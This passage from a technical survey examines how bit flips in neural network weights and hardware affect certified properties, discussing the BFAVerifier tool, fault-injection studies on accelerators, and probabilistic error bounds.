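This argument holds for any number of flips. A list of flipped bits is never longer than the memory that holds the network, so even a fault model that allows any combination of flips stays in NP. The problem also stays in NP when the network uses one weight on many connections, because once the flip is fixed, the weight is a constant wherever it appears, and the polynomial equations that put Wurm's problem in ∃ℝ never arise. The computation needed in practice can still grow enormously with the number of flips, since a verifier has to search through combinations, while a proof only has to list one.

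The problem is also no easier than ordinary verification. Zhang and colleagues show this by placing copies of a network side by side and requiring only that at least one copy gives a correct answer. With more copies than the fault can alter parameters, one copy always escapes damage, so the combined network tolerates the flips exactly when the original network satisfies its property. (They set the number of copies by the bits that may flip in each parameter, which is enough for their default of a single altered parameter.)

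The linear program needs finite weights and exact arithmetic, so it does not cover flips that produce infinity or "not a number". The argument is even simpler for the machine's own arithmetic. Each input is then a finite string of bits, so the proof can supply the flips and the input, and the checker can run the altered computation. This also covers rounding and flips in intermediate values. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification without faults remains NP-complete for quantised networks with a fixed number format, whether the property is a set of linear constraints or a formula about individual bits. Listing the flips as well makes the proof only slightly longer.

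Wurm finds a similar divide in repairing networks, where the aim is to change a few parameters so that the property holds for every input. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP. If they can be any real numbers, Wurm's only upper bound is a class one step above ∃ℝ.

The distinction decides which tools can give exact answers. Wurm warns that adding uncertain weights as variables to a mixed-integer program cannot work in general, because the program would have to multiply two unknowns, and no reformulation of reasonable size can avoid this unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Discrete flips escape the problem. Zhang and colleagues, whose verifier BFAVerifier uses this encoding, give each possible flipped value its own variable that may only be 0 or 1. The weight −3 becomes

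$$-3+8d_1-4d_2+2d_3-d_4,$$

and at most one of the four variables may equal 1. Multiplying this by a neuron's output $z$ creates products such as $d_1z$, but a standard device makes them linear. If $z$ lies between 0 and a known bound $U$, a new variable $p$ can stand for $d_1z$ under the constraints

$$0\le p\le U d_1,\qquad z-U(1-d_1)\le p\le z.$$

The first pair forces $p$ to be 0 when $d_1$ is 0, and the second pair forces $p$ to equal $z$ when $d_1$ is 1. These four linear inequalities therefore replace the product that prevents mixed-integer solvers from handling the continuous problem.

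## Verifiers that include bit flips in the theorem

BFAVerifier extends this encoding from one weight to a whole quantised network. Zhang and colleagues allow up to $n$ bit flips, all in one weight or bias, and tested $n$ = 1, 2 and 4. The tool tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the certified region, whichever parameter the fault hits and whichever of its bits flip. If this is false, the tool returns a fault and an input that together violate the property.

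A mixed-integer program that covered every possible flip in a network would usually be too large to solve. BFAVerifier therefore first applies a test that takes less computation to each parameter separately. This test is sound but incomplete, so it either proves that no permitted fault in the parameter can break the property or is inconclusive. Only the parameters with inconclusive results go into the exact program.

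### Replacing a list of flips with a range

The simplest way to test a parameter is to make each permitted change in turn and run an ordinary verifier on the altered network. Zhang and colleagues call this the naive method and use it as their baseline. An 8-bit parameter has 8 altered versions if one bit may flip and 162 if up to four may flip. Testing each of the roughly 13,000 parameters in an ACAS Xu network with up to four flips would take more than two million runs.

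BFAVerifier works with ranges of values instead. One flip can turn the 8-bit integer 85 into −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. The tool groups these values by sign and encloses each group in the narrowest range, which gives −43 alone and 21 to 117. It can then cover all eight flips with two analyses, one per range. With up to four flips, the ranges grow to −127 to −1 and 0 to 127, and two analyses still cover all 162 combinations of flips.

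A range also contains values that no permitted flip produces, such as 50 in the one-flip case. A proof for the whole range still covers the flips, but the test may fail because of a value that can't occur. Continuous weight ranges also make the exact problem so hard in Wurm's proof, but that difficulty doesn't arise here because this step only has to find valid bounds, not exact ones.

### Carrying a weight range through the network

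The bounds come from an extension of DeepPoly, a verification method. DeepPoly limits each neuron's output with two linear formulas, one below it and one above. To bound a score, it substitutes these formulas backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain, and then computes the worst case from the input ranges. For a ReLU that could be either on or off, the upper formula is the same straight line that Weng and colleagues use. The lower formula is either zero or the ReLU's input, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two formulas.

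Zhang and colleagues' extension, SymPoly, lets a weight be a range too, so the analysis has to bound the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain neuron output. Suppose the sum entering a neuron lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the weight on the neuron's output lies between 0.1 and 0.7. DeepPoly's lower formula in this case is the sum itself, which gives the output a lower bound of −0.4, although ReLU never outputs a negative number. Bounding the output first and then multiplying gives a lowest product of 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28.

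SymPoly treats the weight and the ReLU as one function. Because the ReLU's true output is never negative, the smallest weight always gives the smallest product, so SymPoly multiplies the lower formula by 0.1. The bound becomes −0.04, much closer to the true minimum of 0. The bounds are looser if a weight range includes both positive and negative values, so BFAVerifier separates the flipped values by sign. A range for a bias only shifts the sum and adds no imprecision.

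In the 4-bit network of the previous section, this method clears the flip from 7 to 3 in the weight from $x_2$ to neuron 2, which the margin condition could not. One flip can also change this weight to −1, 5 or 6. SymPoly analyses the range from 3 to 7, which is 0.3 to 0.7 after multiplication by the step size. The sum inside neuron 2 is then at least $0.3x_1+0.3x_2$, which is at least 0.3 throughout the region. Class 1 leads by a seventh of this sum, so by at least about 0.043, and one analysis therefore clears the flips to 3, 5 and 6.

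### Splitting the range and solving exactly

If SymPoly can't prove the property for a range, BFAVerifier splits the range at its midpoint, narrows each half to the flipped values inside it, and tries again. The range from 21 to 117 would become 21 to 69 and 81 to 117. This continues until BFAVerifier has a proof for every piece or fails on a piece that contains only one value, which leaves the parameter unresolved. At worst, BFAVerifier checks every flipped value separately, as the naive method does.

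Unresolved parameters, which Zhang and colleagues sometimes call "vulnerable", can be safe. In the 4-bit network, flipping the sign bit of the weight between $x_1$ and neuron 2 changes it from 3 to −5. The sum inside the neuron then ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, and DeepPoly's lower formula again allows an output of −0.4, which would let class 2 win. The flip actually causes at worst a tie, which goes to class 1, so it is safe. The sign flip that changes −3 to 5 also remains unresolved, but it is harmful.

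The exact program settles such cases. It gives a 0-or-1 variable to every altered value of every unresolved parameter, and the solver searches for one parameter, one altered value and one input that together make a wrong class win. If no such combination exists, the network tolerates every fault in the fault model. With 8-bit parameters and up to four flips, each unresolved parameter adds 162 variables, so the program stays manageable only if the fast test has cleared nearly all the parameters.

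This second step makes the method complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Zhang and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi and generally allowed one hour per task. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances, so the reservation that Katz and colleagues stated about their own solver also applies to Gurobi's verdicts.

To measure how much time the ranges save, Zhang and colleagues compared the first step with the naive method on 28 MNIST networks. They sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases per layer and used 60 input regions for each network. At 8 bits, the naive method took about 488 hours on graphics processors, while BFAVerifier took about 15. At 4 bits, the times were 73 and 14 hours. The naive method's running time depends on the number of altered versions, which, summed over the three values of $n$, is 206 for an 8-bit parameter and 29 for a 4-bit one.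 BFAVerifier's running time hardly changes because it usually needs only a few analyses per parameter in either format.

The saving came with almost no loss of precision. BFAVerifier cleared 100% (to two decimal places) of the parameters that the naive method cleared, and in some settings about 0.1% more. It can clear more because a range can lead to different linear formulas, which are occasionally tighter. Without the splitting step, it would have missed up to 0.59% of the parameters.

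### Proved collision-avoidance networks under bit flips

The ACAS Xu experiment bears most directly on how often flips break certified properties, because a verifier had already proved every property tested for the fault-free network. Zhang and colleagues used 45 retrained networks with the original architecture, since DeepPoly could prove few properties of the original networks. They quantised the networks to 8 bits and kept the 55 network-property pairs for which DeepPoly could prove the property. BFAVerifier then analysed each pair with up to 1, 2 and 4 flipped bits in any one parameter, for a total of 165 tasks.

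| Situation and required advice | Tasks | Parameters cleared by the range test | Refuted | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: weak left | 24 | 99.8% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: weak right | 27 | 99.9% | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: strong left | 24 | 99.9% | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: strong right | 27 | 99.7% | 27 | 0 | 0 |
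| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 21 | 98.0% | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 99.5% | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 165 | | 133 | 14 | 18 |

BFAVerifier refuted 133 of the 165 claims and proved only 14. Nearly all of the proved claims are in the last row. It proved only one of the 123 claims about properties that require a turn.

The 165 tasks are not independent, because a single flip that breaks a property also counts as a failure when the fault model allows two or four flips. The published totals do not list single-flip failures separately, but this overlap implies a minimum number of them. All 24 "weak left" tasks failed, so all eight networks in that row must fail with one flipped bit. The same reasoning gives at least 8 of 9, 7 of 8, 9 of 9 and 6 of 7 networks in the next four rows. At least 38 of the 55 certified properties (69%) therefore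 fail if the wrong single bit flips.

Zhang and colleagues' selection of properties probably didn't exaggerate this fragility. DeepPoly's bounds are loose, so the properties it can prove tend to hold with some margin. Properties that need a more exact verifier may well be easier for bit flips to break.

Yet the range test cleared between 98.0% and 99.9% of parameters on average. The 133 failures are consistent with this because the theorem covers all parameters, so one vulnerable parameter is enough to refute it. In a network with 13,000 parameters, the remaining 0.1% to 2% is 13 to 260 parameters. The 4-bit network is an extreme example. If ties go to class 1, five of its eight weights are safe against any single flip, but the network fails because the other three are not.

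An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one vulnerable parameter, so the failures are the relevant result for such an attack. For faults that hit parameters at random, the share of unresolved parameters matters more. The chance that such a fault breaks the property is at most that share, which averages between 0.1% and 2% in these tests. The true chance is probably lower, because some unresolved parameters are safe and a vulnerable parameter usually has harmless bits too. A broken property means that the network gives wrong advice somewhere in the region, but perhaps for very few inputs.

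In the ACAS Xu networks, earlier layers had a higher proportion of unresolved parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers extract features that all later layers depend on, and recommend protecting the early layers first. However, the layer counts come from the range test, so loosening bounds may explain part of the pattern, as they probably explain the shrinking certified ranges that Weng and colleagues found. In the small MNIST networks, the middle layers had the most unresolved parameters.

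### Digit classifiers, small and larger

The results for MNIST are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues give details for 120 tasks on six small 8-bit networks, where each task allows one flipped bit and covers a single image instead of a region. BFAVerifier refuted 69 of these tasks and proved 51.

The result depended much more on the network than on the image. All 20 images failed for the networks with three layers of 10 neurons, five layers of 10 and five layers of 50, and all 20 passed for those with three layers of 50 and five layers of 30. The sixth network, with three layers of 30, had 9 failures. A flip that damages a network's answers on nearly every image would produce this pattern, though the totals alone aren't enough to confirm it. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the largest network, with about 52,000 parameters, failed every time.

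The range test left 73 of the 120 tasks open, and 69 of those 73 turned out to be false, so it seldom raised a false alarm about a network as a whole. This is weaker evidence about individual parameters, because an open task may contain one vulnerable parameter and many safe ones that the test left unresolved.

A verifier isn't strictly necessary for single images, because a computer can run the network once for each possible single flip, and the largest of these networks has about 420,000 of them. Testing can't settle the question for a region, which contains far too many images. Zhang and colleagues included regions, and they write that BFAVerifier verified the absence of attacks in all 2,160 tasks on small networks. They must mean that it reached a verdict on every task, since the 2,160 include the 69 refuted tasks.

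They also tested two larger ReLU networks, one with three layers of 100 neurons and one with five. Each row of the table combines 120 tasks across both networks and all three values of $n$. The pixel changes are presumably measured in steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Bits per parameter | Largest pixel change | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 118 | 2 | 0 |
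| 4 | 4 | 76 | 5 | 39 |
| 8 | 0 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 65 | 6 | 49 |

BFAVerifier proved 612 of these 720 tasks and refuted 20. All 88 timeouts came from the largest regions. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to four hours, the solver settled more of the open tasks, and the number of proofs grew more than the number of refutations. (For the three-layer network, the paper prints 360 solved tasks out of 360. This must be a misprint for 326, because the same row lists 34 timeouts.)

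These proofs mean much less if they cover only a sample of parameters, as the speed comparison did. Zhang and colleagues state that the runs on ACAS Xu and the small MNIST networks covered every parameter, but they don't say so for the larger networks. The running times suggest that those runs also covered every parameter. With one flip and single images, the range test took about 350 seconds for the small network with 52,000 parameters and about 720 seconds for the two larger ones, which average 120,000 parameters. Testing a sample like the one in the speed comparison would have taken only seconds.

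The largest network with complete results has 129,900 parameters. The study also includes networks with up to 6.1 million parameters, but only in the sampled speed comparison.

Zhang and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusions that larger networks appear more robust and that fewer bits per parameter also help. The network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on every image, while a smaller one passed on every image. The case for fewer bits rests mainly on 7 refuted tasks at 4 bits compared with 13 at 8 bits, and many of those tasks differ only in the number of flips allowed.

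No experiment isolates why the ACAS Xu properties broke so much more easily than those of the larger digit classifiers. One likely reason is that the ACAS Xu certified regions are larger. An MNIST region contains one image and slight variations of it, whereas an ACAS Xu region covers ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Somewhere in such a large region the margin may be very small, even if it is large at a typical input. The ACAS Xu networks also have only 50 neurons per layer, so a single weight may have more influence.

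### Faults outside the theorem

BFAVerifier's proofs cover faults in only one parameter. SymPoly can handle several weight ranges at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of faulty parameters. An ACAS Xu network has about 85 million pairs of parameters. The range test took about six minutes to check every parameter of such a network individually, and at the same speed, checking every pair would take about four weeks per task. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs so that one analysis could clear many of them.

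This limit matters for servers with error-correcting memory, where only errors of three or more bits in a 64-bit word can go undetected. Each word holds eight 8-bit parameters, and BFAVerifier's proof for up to four flips covers such an error only if all the changed data bits belong to the same parameter, which the memory doesn't guarantee. The one-parameter model fits memory without error correction much better, because isolated flips get through there.

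In a convolutional layer, one flip changes a shared weight at every position where the layer uses it. Zhang and colleagues show how to rewrite a convolutional layer as an ordinary one with repeated weights, so their method still applies. The number of cases to check doesn't increase, but the analysis approximates the altered weight at every position, and the errors add up. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loss of precision may be significant, and their experiments include no convolutional networks.

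Networks with other activation functions get only the first step, the range test. Zhang and colleagues derived SymPoly bounds for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped functions, but a mixed-integer program can't represent these functions exactly. On two networks with three layers of 100 neurons, the range test proved 347 of 360 tasks with sigmoid and 311 with tanh, and left the rest undecided.

The experiments also exclude floating-point networks. The method would need only different ranges to handle them, but exponent flips would make some of those ranges enormous. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can almost always compromise such a network, so demonstrating attacks is more useful than trying to prove their absence. Their argument is reasonable for flips an attacker chooses, but it doesn't address random flips, for which it would still be useful to know what share of the parameters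 and bits a verifier can prove safe.

The fault model also excludes flips in neuron outputs and in program code. Zhang and colleagues quantise only the parameters. The network converts them back to floating-point numbers before use and does all its arithmetic in floating point, where a flip could change an intermediate value enormously. A proof from BFAVerifier does not cover such a flip, even if it lasts for only one calculation.

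When a claim is refuted, the range test still produces a list that contains every vulnerable parameter. An operator could use the list to protect only those parameters, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also use it to choose a target.

### Weight ranges in Bayesian networks

Before BFAVerifier, researchers had propagated weight ranges through networks to assess the safety of Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and it draws a set of weights from this distribution when it runs. A natural measure of its safety is the probability that the drawn network satisfies the property for every input in the region.

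*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the probability that a network is safe by looking for safe boxes. A box gives each weight an interval, and it is safe if every network with weights inside it satisfies the property for every input in the region. If the boxes do not overlap, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of safety. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also looks for boxes in which every network is unsafe, which gives an upper bound.

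Each safe box also certifies a network whose weights may all change at once, as long as each weight stays within its interval. BFAVerifier instead covers the case where one weight may change by a large amount and the others stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier interval method resembles the less precise way of bounding a product, which gave −0.28 rather than −0.04 in the example above.

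*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) extends safe boxes to controllers, whose outputs affect the inputs they receive next. A series of individually acceptable actions can still lead such a system into danger, so the method trains a second function as a safety certificate. Roughly speaking, this function marks out a set of states that includes the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones, and that the system can't leave while the weights stay in the box. Once a verifier has confirmed these conditions, the controller is safe indefinitely. The controller can reject any draw of weights outside the box before it acts.

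The same rejection rule could in principle protect against bit flips. If a device checked every stored weight against its interval before using it, any number of undetected flips would leave the network inside the certified box, provided the limits and the checking program were themselves intact. But one step of an 8-bit weight is often larger than the changes that Weng and colleagues could certify, even for one image and one layer at a time. The check would then accept only the original value of each weight, and comparing the weights with a stored copy does the same without a safety proof.

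## Experiments that flip bits at random

Most of the evidence on networks too large for BFAVerifier, and on flips inside the processor, comes from fault injection. An experimenter picks a bit and a moment at random, flips the bit, runs the network, and compares the output with a fault-free run on the same input. The share of runs with a wrong output is an estimate of how often a random flip does harm.

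If the outputs with and without the flip agree, engineers call the fault masked. If they don't, the machine may have crashed, which someone will notice, or returned a wrong result without warning. The experimenter decides what counts as wrong. For image classifiers, it is usually a change in the top label, so a flip that shrinks the margin almost to zero still counts as harmless.

### Software, chip models and neutron beams

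The simplest method flips a bit of a weight or of a neuron's output in an ordinary machine-learning program. This is fast and imitates a flip in main memory well, because there the stored weight does change. But it misses most of the faults that can occur inside a processor, where one-bit storage cells called flip-flops hold data between steps of a calculation. Some flip-flops hold control signals, such as the size of the current layer, and these don't correspond to anything in the software network.

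A simulation of the chip's circuit design can flip the bit in any flip-flop at any clock cycle, including those that hold control signals. But it is extremely slow and requires a design that manufacturers seldom publish. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) estimates that a statistically useful campaign on one accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, would take more than 100 million processor hours. Researchers who run such simulations also tend to assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so the results provide little information about bit flips in stored weights.

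A neutron beam flips bits in real hardware at many times the natural rate. The physics determines which bits flip, and sometimes several flip at once. However, the experimenter usually sees only the outcome, not which bits flipped. There are also few events, and the result applies to one device.

### Flips inside accelerators

He and colleagues combined the speed of software with the accuracy of a chip model. They studied NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia, and worked out which neurons a flip in each kind of flip-flop can corrupt. This depends on how the chip reuses data. A flip in a weight on its way into on-chip memory affects every neuron that uses the weight, but a flip in the copy beside the multipliers affects at most 16 neurons, because the chip fetches a fresh copy after that. For flip-flops that control a whole layer, He and colleagues assumed that every flip during use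 causes a failure.

They checked these rules against 60,000 injections into the chip model, of which 10,028 corrupted a layer's output or made the chip hang. In 8,262 of those cases the flip hit an input, a weight or a sum, and the rules always predicted the affected neurons and their wrong values exactly. The assumption about control signals was slightly pessimistic, as about 9.5% of control-signal faults were harmless.

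Using these rules, He and colleagues ran 46 million injections in software. For Yolo, a network that finds objects in images, they counted a failure whenever the quality score moved by more than 10%, which gave 9.5 failures per billion hours of operation (FIT). The strictest automotive safety level, ASIL-D, allows fewer than 10 FIT for a self-driving car's entire chipset. NVDLA's flip-flops take up about 2% of the chip area, so He and colleagues allotted them 0.2 FIT. Control signals for whole layers caused the largest share of failures, but three image classifiers stayed above 0.2 FIT even when those signals were assumed never to fail.

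They also calculated the failure rate in the usual way, by flipping single bits in the software network's own variables. The result was up to 25 times too low.

*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) traces part of this kind of error to the way common tools choose their targets. The tools treat all weights and neuron outputs as equally likely to suffer a flip, but in a chip, a value is more exposed the longer it stays in a flip-flop. The paper models a fault as hitting a random cell in a grid with a row for each flip-flop and a column for each clock cycle, so the chance that it hits a value is the share of cells the value occupies. In two small digit classifiers, values in the last layer were about a hundred times less exposed than values in earlier layers.

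Their remedy weights the accuracy after each fault by the probability of that fault. Since testing every fault is impossible, they estimate the weighted average by importance sampling, which samples the faults that contribute most to the average more often and then corrects for the oversampling. They compared their exposure model with more than 2.6 billion simulated faults in a chip design, and concluded that flips reduce accuracy far more than the common tools suggest. Adjusting for fault probability matters less for stored weights, because a bit in main memory stays in its cell the whole time, which makes equal probabilities a reasonable starting point.

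Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) later applied chip-level injection to a commercial product in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. They injected over 2 million faults for each of three networks, two image classifiers and a speech recogniser with between 1.1 and 23 million parameters. All four versions of the accelerator failed to meet ASIL-D, although they met the next two levels down. It is unclear by how much they missed it. The paper sets a limit of $10^{-16}$ silent errors per inference for the smallest version, but the measured rates are below that limit in the introduction and at or above it in the results section. The limit also corresponds to a budget ten times larger than the 0.12 FIT stated in the paper, and the accelerator would miss the smaller budget by more.

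Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested physical hardware in a neutron beam in *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip* (2023). They built a small processor and an accelerator on a programmable chip whose wiring neutrons don't disturb, and ran LeNet5, a small digit classifier, in the beam for four days. About 72% of the events in the accelerator were tolerable. The ordinary processor core that runs the program was the most vulnerable part of the system. A flip there may not produce an altered network at all, so even a verifier that allowed for every flip in the weights would miss it.

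### Why most flips are masked

Masking happens in stages. He and colleagues ran 60,000 chip-level injections, and 83% of the flips never reached the layer's output. Many flip-flops are idle at any moment, such as those for floating-point work while the network uses integers, or those in a multiplier that is waiting for data.

A flip that corrupts a neuron may still not affect the final output. A wrong weight has no effect if its input is zero, and ReLU removes any error that leaves a sum negative. A classifier's label also stays the same if the order of its scores does. Large errors are much less likely to disappear. A study by He and colleagues looked at faults that corrupted exactly one neuron in image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point numbers. The chance of a wrong label was below 4% if the neuron's output moved by 100 or less, and above 45% if it moved by more. The number of wrong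 neurons matters too. When about 10% of a layer's neurons were wrong, the final output was correct only about 15% of the time.

The size of the error depends on which bit flips, and *From Arithmetic to Logic* gives a formula for integers. Suppose each bit of a neuron's $B$-bit weights $w_i$ flips independently with probability $p$. For inputs $x_i$, the expected squared change in the neuron's sum is

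$$p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2\;+\;p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2.$$

When $p$ is small, the first term dominates. Its fraction is the sum of the squared place values, $1+4+16$ and so on, which comes to 21,845 for 8 bits. The sign bit accounts for 16,384 of this, or 75%, and the next bit for another 19%. The six lower bits together contribute about 6%, which is why most random flips in an 8-bit weight have little effect.

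*From Arithmetic to Logic* concludes that lower precision makes networks more resilient, but its formula for integers measures error in integer steps, which are larger when there are fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues scale weights so that the largest maps to 127 for 8 bits or 7 for 4 bits. Dividing the fraction in the formula by $127^2$ or $7^2$ therefore converts it to real units, giving 1.35 for 8 bits and 1.73 for 4 bits. At the same flip rate per bit, 4-bit weights are slightly worse off. A single flip causes about 2.6 times as much squared error on average in a 4-bit weight, but the network has half as many bits that can flip.

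Cheng and colleagues injected 102.4 million flips into weights and found that flips in low-precision data were more likely to change the classification. In experiments by He and colleagues, failure rates were generally higher with 8-bit than with 16-bit integers. Both integer formats failed less often in most cases than 16-bit floating point, where a flip in the exponent can change a value far more.

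### Thousands of flips at once

Some chips run their memory at a reduced voltage to save energy, which causes a fraction of the memory cells to fail. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) imitates this by flipping random bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million 8-bit weights. The test error is averaged over 50 random patterns of flips. The table compares a network that has a separate step size for each layer with one that uses a single step size throughout.

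| Share of bits flipped | Approximate number of flips | Test error, step size per layer | Test error, one step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.36% | 4.63% |
| 0.01% | 4,400 | 4.82% | 10.70% |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | 5.51% | 86.01% |
| 0.5% | 220,000 | 24.76% | 90.71% |
| 1% | 440,000 | 72.65% | 90.57% |

Guessing at random gives an error of 90%. With a single step size for the whole network, the layer with the largest weights determines the step for all the others, so a flip in a layer of small weights can produce a value much larger than the other weights in that layer. The two networks are almost equally accurate without faults, so ordinary testing would not reveal the difference in how they respond to bit flips.

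In the better network, 4,400 flips lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, whereas in the ACAS Xu result one well-placed flip broke at least 38 of 55 certified properties. The two results come from different networks and also measure different things. A fault that ruins a few inputs hardly changes average accuracy, but ruining even one is enough to make a certificate fail.

None of these experiments included a large language model. The closest was a translation network in He and colleagues' study. Tyagi and colleagues noted in the Arm study that there is no settled definition of a silent error for language models. This is presumably in part because many different answers can be acceptable. One bit in 16 of a BF16 weight is the top exponent bit, so roughly 6% of random flips should make a weight enormous. This share is the same in a bigger model, which also has more bits exposed.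 Experiments would be needed to find out how many of those enormous weights would change an answer.

### Probabilistic guarantees

A measured error rate comes from a finite sample, and Stutz and colleagues bound how far it can be from the truth. They test $n$ images on $l$ randomly damaged copies of the network. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average error is less than the measured one plus

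$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{n}}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{n/l}\Big).$$

For 10,000 images and a million damaged copies, the added term is 4.1 percentage points at 99% confidence. (The paper prints $\delta=0.99$, but 4.1 is the value for $\delta=0.01$.) Ten times as many images would reduce it to 1.7 points. With 10,000 images, even infinitely many damaged copies would reduce it only to 3.7 points.

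The images must be drawn independently, and so must the patterns of flips, but the bits within one pattern need not be independent. If real faults strike whole columns of a memory, the bound still holds as long as the experimenter draws patterns with the same tendency. Stutz and colleagues measured one chip whose errors ran along columns and were mostly flips from 0 to 1. The bound is weak as a safety guarantee because it covers an average over images and faults, so a network that fails on the same 1% of images under every fault can still satisfy it.

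El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, bound the probability of a large output error without sampling any faults. They assume that each neuron fails independently with a small probability $p$ and outputs zero when it fails. They calculate the mean and variance of the output error and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean.

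The simplest example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues is a network that averages $n$ inputs, all equal to 1. If each input independently drops to 0 with probability $p$, the output falls by $p$ on average, with a variance of about $p/n$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $p=0.001$, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a drop of 0.01 or more to about 1.2%. The true chance is about one in ten million, because such a drop requires at least ten of the thousand inputs to fail. To compensate for such loose bounds, the researchers run several copies of the network and take the median output. If each copy is wrong less than a third of the time and the copies fail independently, the chance of a wrong median shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. In a test on MNIST, they needed 20 copies to guarantee a failure probability of $10^{-5}$.

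The guarantee holds only when faults are rare, layers are wide and the network is smooth, with neighbouring neurons behaving alike. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their approximation fails for ReLU. The fault model also represents bit flips poorly. Losing a neuron resembles the mildest kind of exponent flip, which shrinks a weight to almost nothing, but the model includes nothing like a flip that makes a weight enormous.

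The expected-error formula is more general because it allows a flip in any bit. It can also be used to bound a probability, since by Markov's inequality the chance that a neuron's sum changes by at least $t$ is at most the expected squared change divided by $t^2$. For neuron 2 of the 4-bit network, with weights 3 and 7 and input (1, 1), the expected squared change is $170\,p(1-p)+484\,p^2$ squared steps, or about 0.17 for $p=0.001$. The sum has to fall by 10 steps before the neuron turns off, so the chance that it turns off is at most 0.17%. Counting the combinations directly gives a chance of about seven in a million, because at least two bits have to flip.

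The method doesn't give useful results for 32-bit floating point. If the top exponent bit is 0, the expected square of the weight includes the original square multiplied by $p\times2^{256}$, and $2^{256}$ is about $10^{77}$. The expectation is then enormous for any realistic $p$, even though nearly every run is free of faults and the analysis already leaves out infinity and "not a number". The formula also depends on bits flipping independently. *From Arithmetic to Logic* notes that bursts and failures of whole memory lines would add further terms, and warns against using its figures as predictions for such faults.

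Probabilistic model checking makes the inputs random instead of the fault. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) models a 4 × 4 grid of multipliers in which one bit is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. A program compares the faulty grid with a perfect one on every possible input and adds up the probabilities of the inputs for which they differ, which gives the exact error probability. An error probability of zero would amount to a small certificate, because no input with a positive probability could produce a wrong output.

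Stuck bits in higher positions and more layers generally raised the error probability. In one exception, the stuck bit added exactly $2^{10}$ to a 10-bit total, which overflowed and left the total unchanged, hiding the fault. Kundu and colleagues draw the input to each neuron separately, which assumes that inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated. The method also can't scale far, because four 4-bit inputs already have 65,536 combinations and an MNIST image has 784 8-bit pixels.

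### What a sample can say about every flip

Suppose an experimenter tries 3,000 random flips and none does harm. If a share $q$ of all possible flips were harmful, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 0.1%. So the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of flips are harmful. An ACAS Xu network with 8-bit parameters has about 106,000 bits, so this bound still allows about 106 harmful flips, any one of which would refute the claim that the network tolerates every single-bit flip.

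The exhaustive ACAS Xu analysis found a similar pattern, with a small share of suspect parameters in networks that nearly always failed. If 13 bits in such a network were harmful, 3,000 random flips would miss all of them 69% of the time. If only one bit were harmful, an experimenter who never repeats a flip would have to test 95% of the bits, or about 101,000, to have a 95% chance of finding it. It would then make more sense to test the remaining 5,000 too and be certain.

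Random sampling can miss some of the most damaging flips. Quantised networks often store one floating-point scale for a whole layer, and a flip in that scale changes every weight in the layer. *From Arithmetic to Logic* treats this as an unlikely but potentially catastrophic failure. In a layer with 10,000 8-bit weights, an 8-bit offset and a 32-bit scale, the top exponent bit of the scale is one of 80,040 bits. A random sample of 3,000 flips would miss it 96% of the time. BFAVerifier would also miss it, because its fault model covers weights and biases but not the scale.

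The calculation so far assumes that the experimenter can tell whether a flip is harmful. In most studies the experimenter can't, because they run each altered network only on test inputs. If every trial combines a random flip with a random input, 3,000 trials without a failure show only that at most 0.1% of the *combinations* fail. Every bit could still be harmful if each flip causes failures on fewer than one input in a thousand. The flip from −3 to 5 in the 4-bit network is an example on a larger scale, since a test at the centre never reveals it.

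A sound verifier can close this second gap. For each altered network, the experimenter would use it to check whether the property still holds throughout the region, instead of running the network on test images, and would count every "no" and every timeout as a failure. If all 3,000 networks pass, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of faults drawn from the same distribution break the certified property. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds per query, this would take at most about four days for an ACAS Xu property. This probabilistic bound may be enough for faults caused by radiation or weak memory cells, if the operator also knows how often bits flip in the machine.

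## Experiments that search for the most damaging bits

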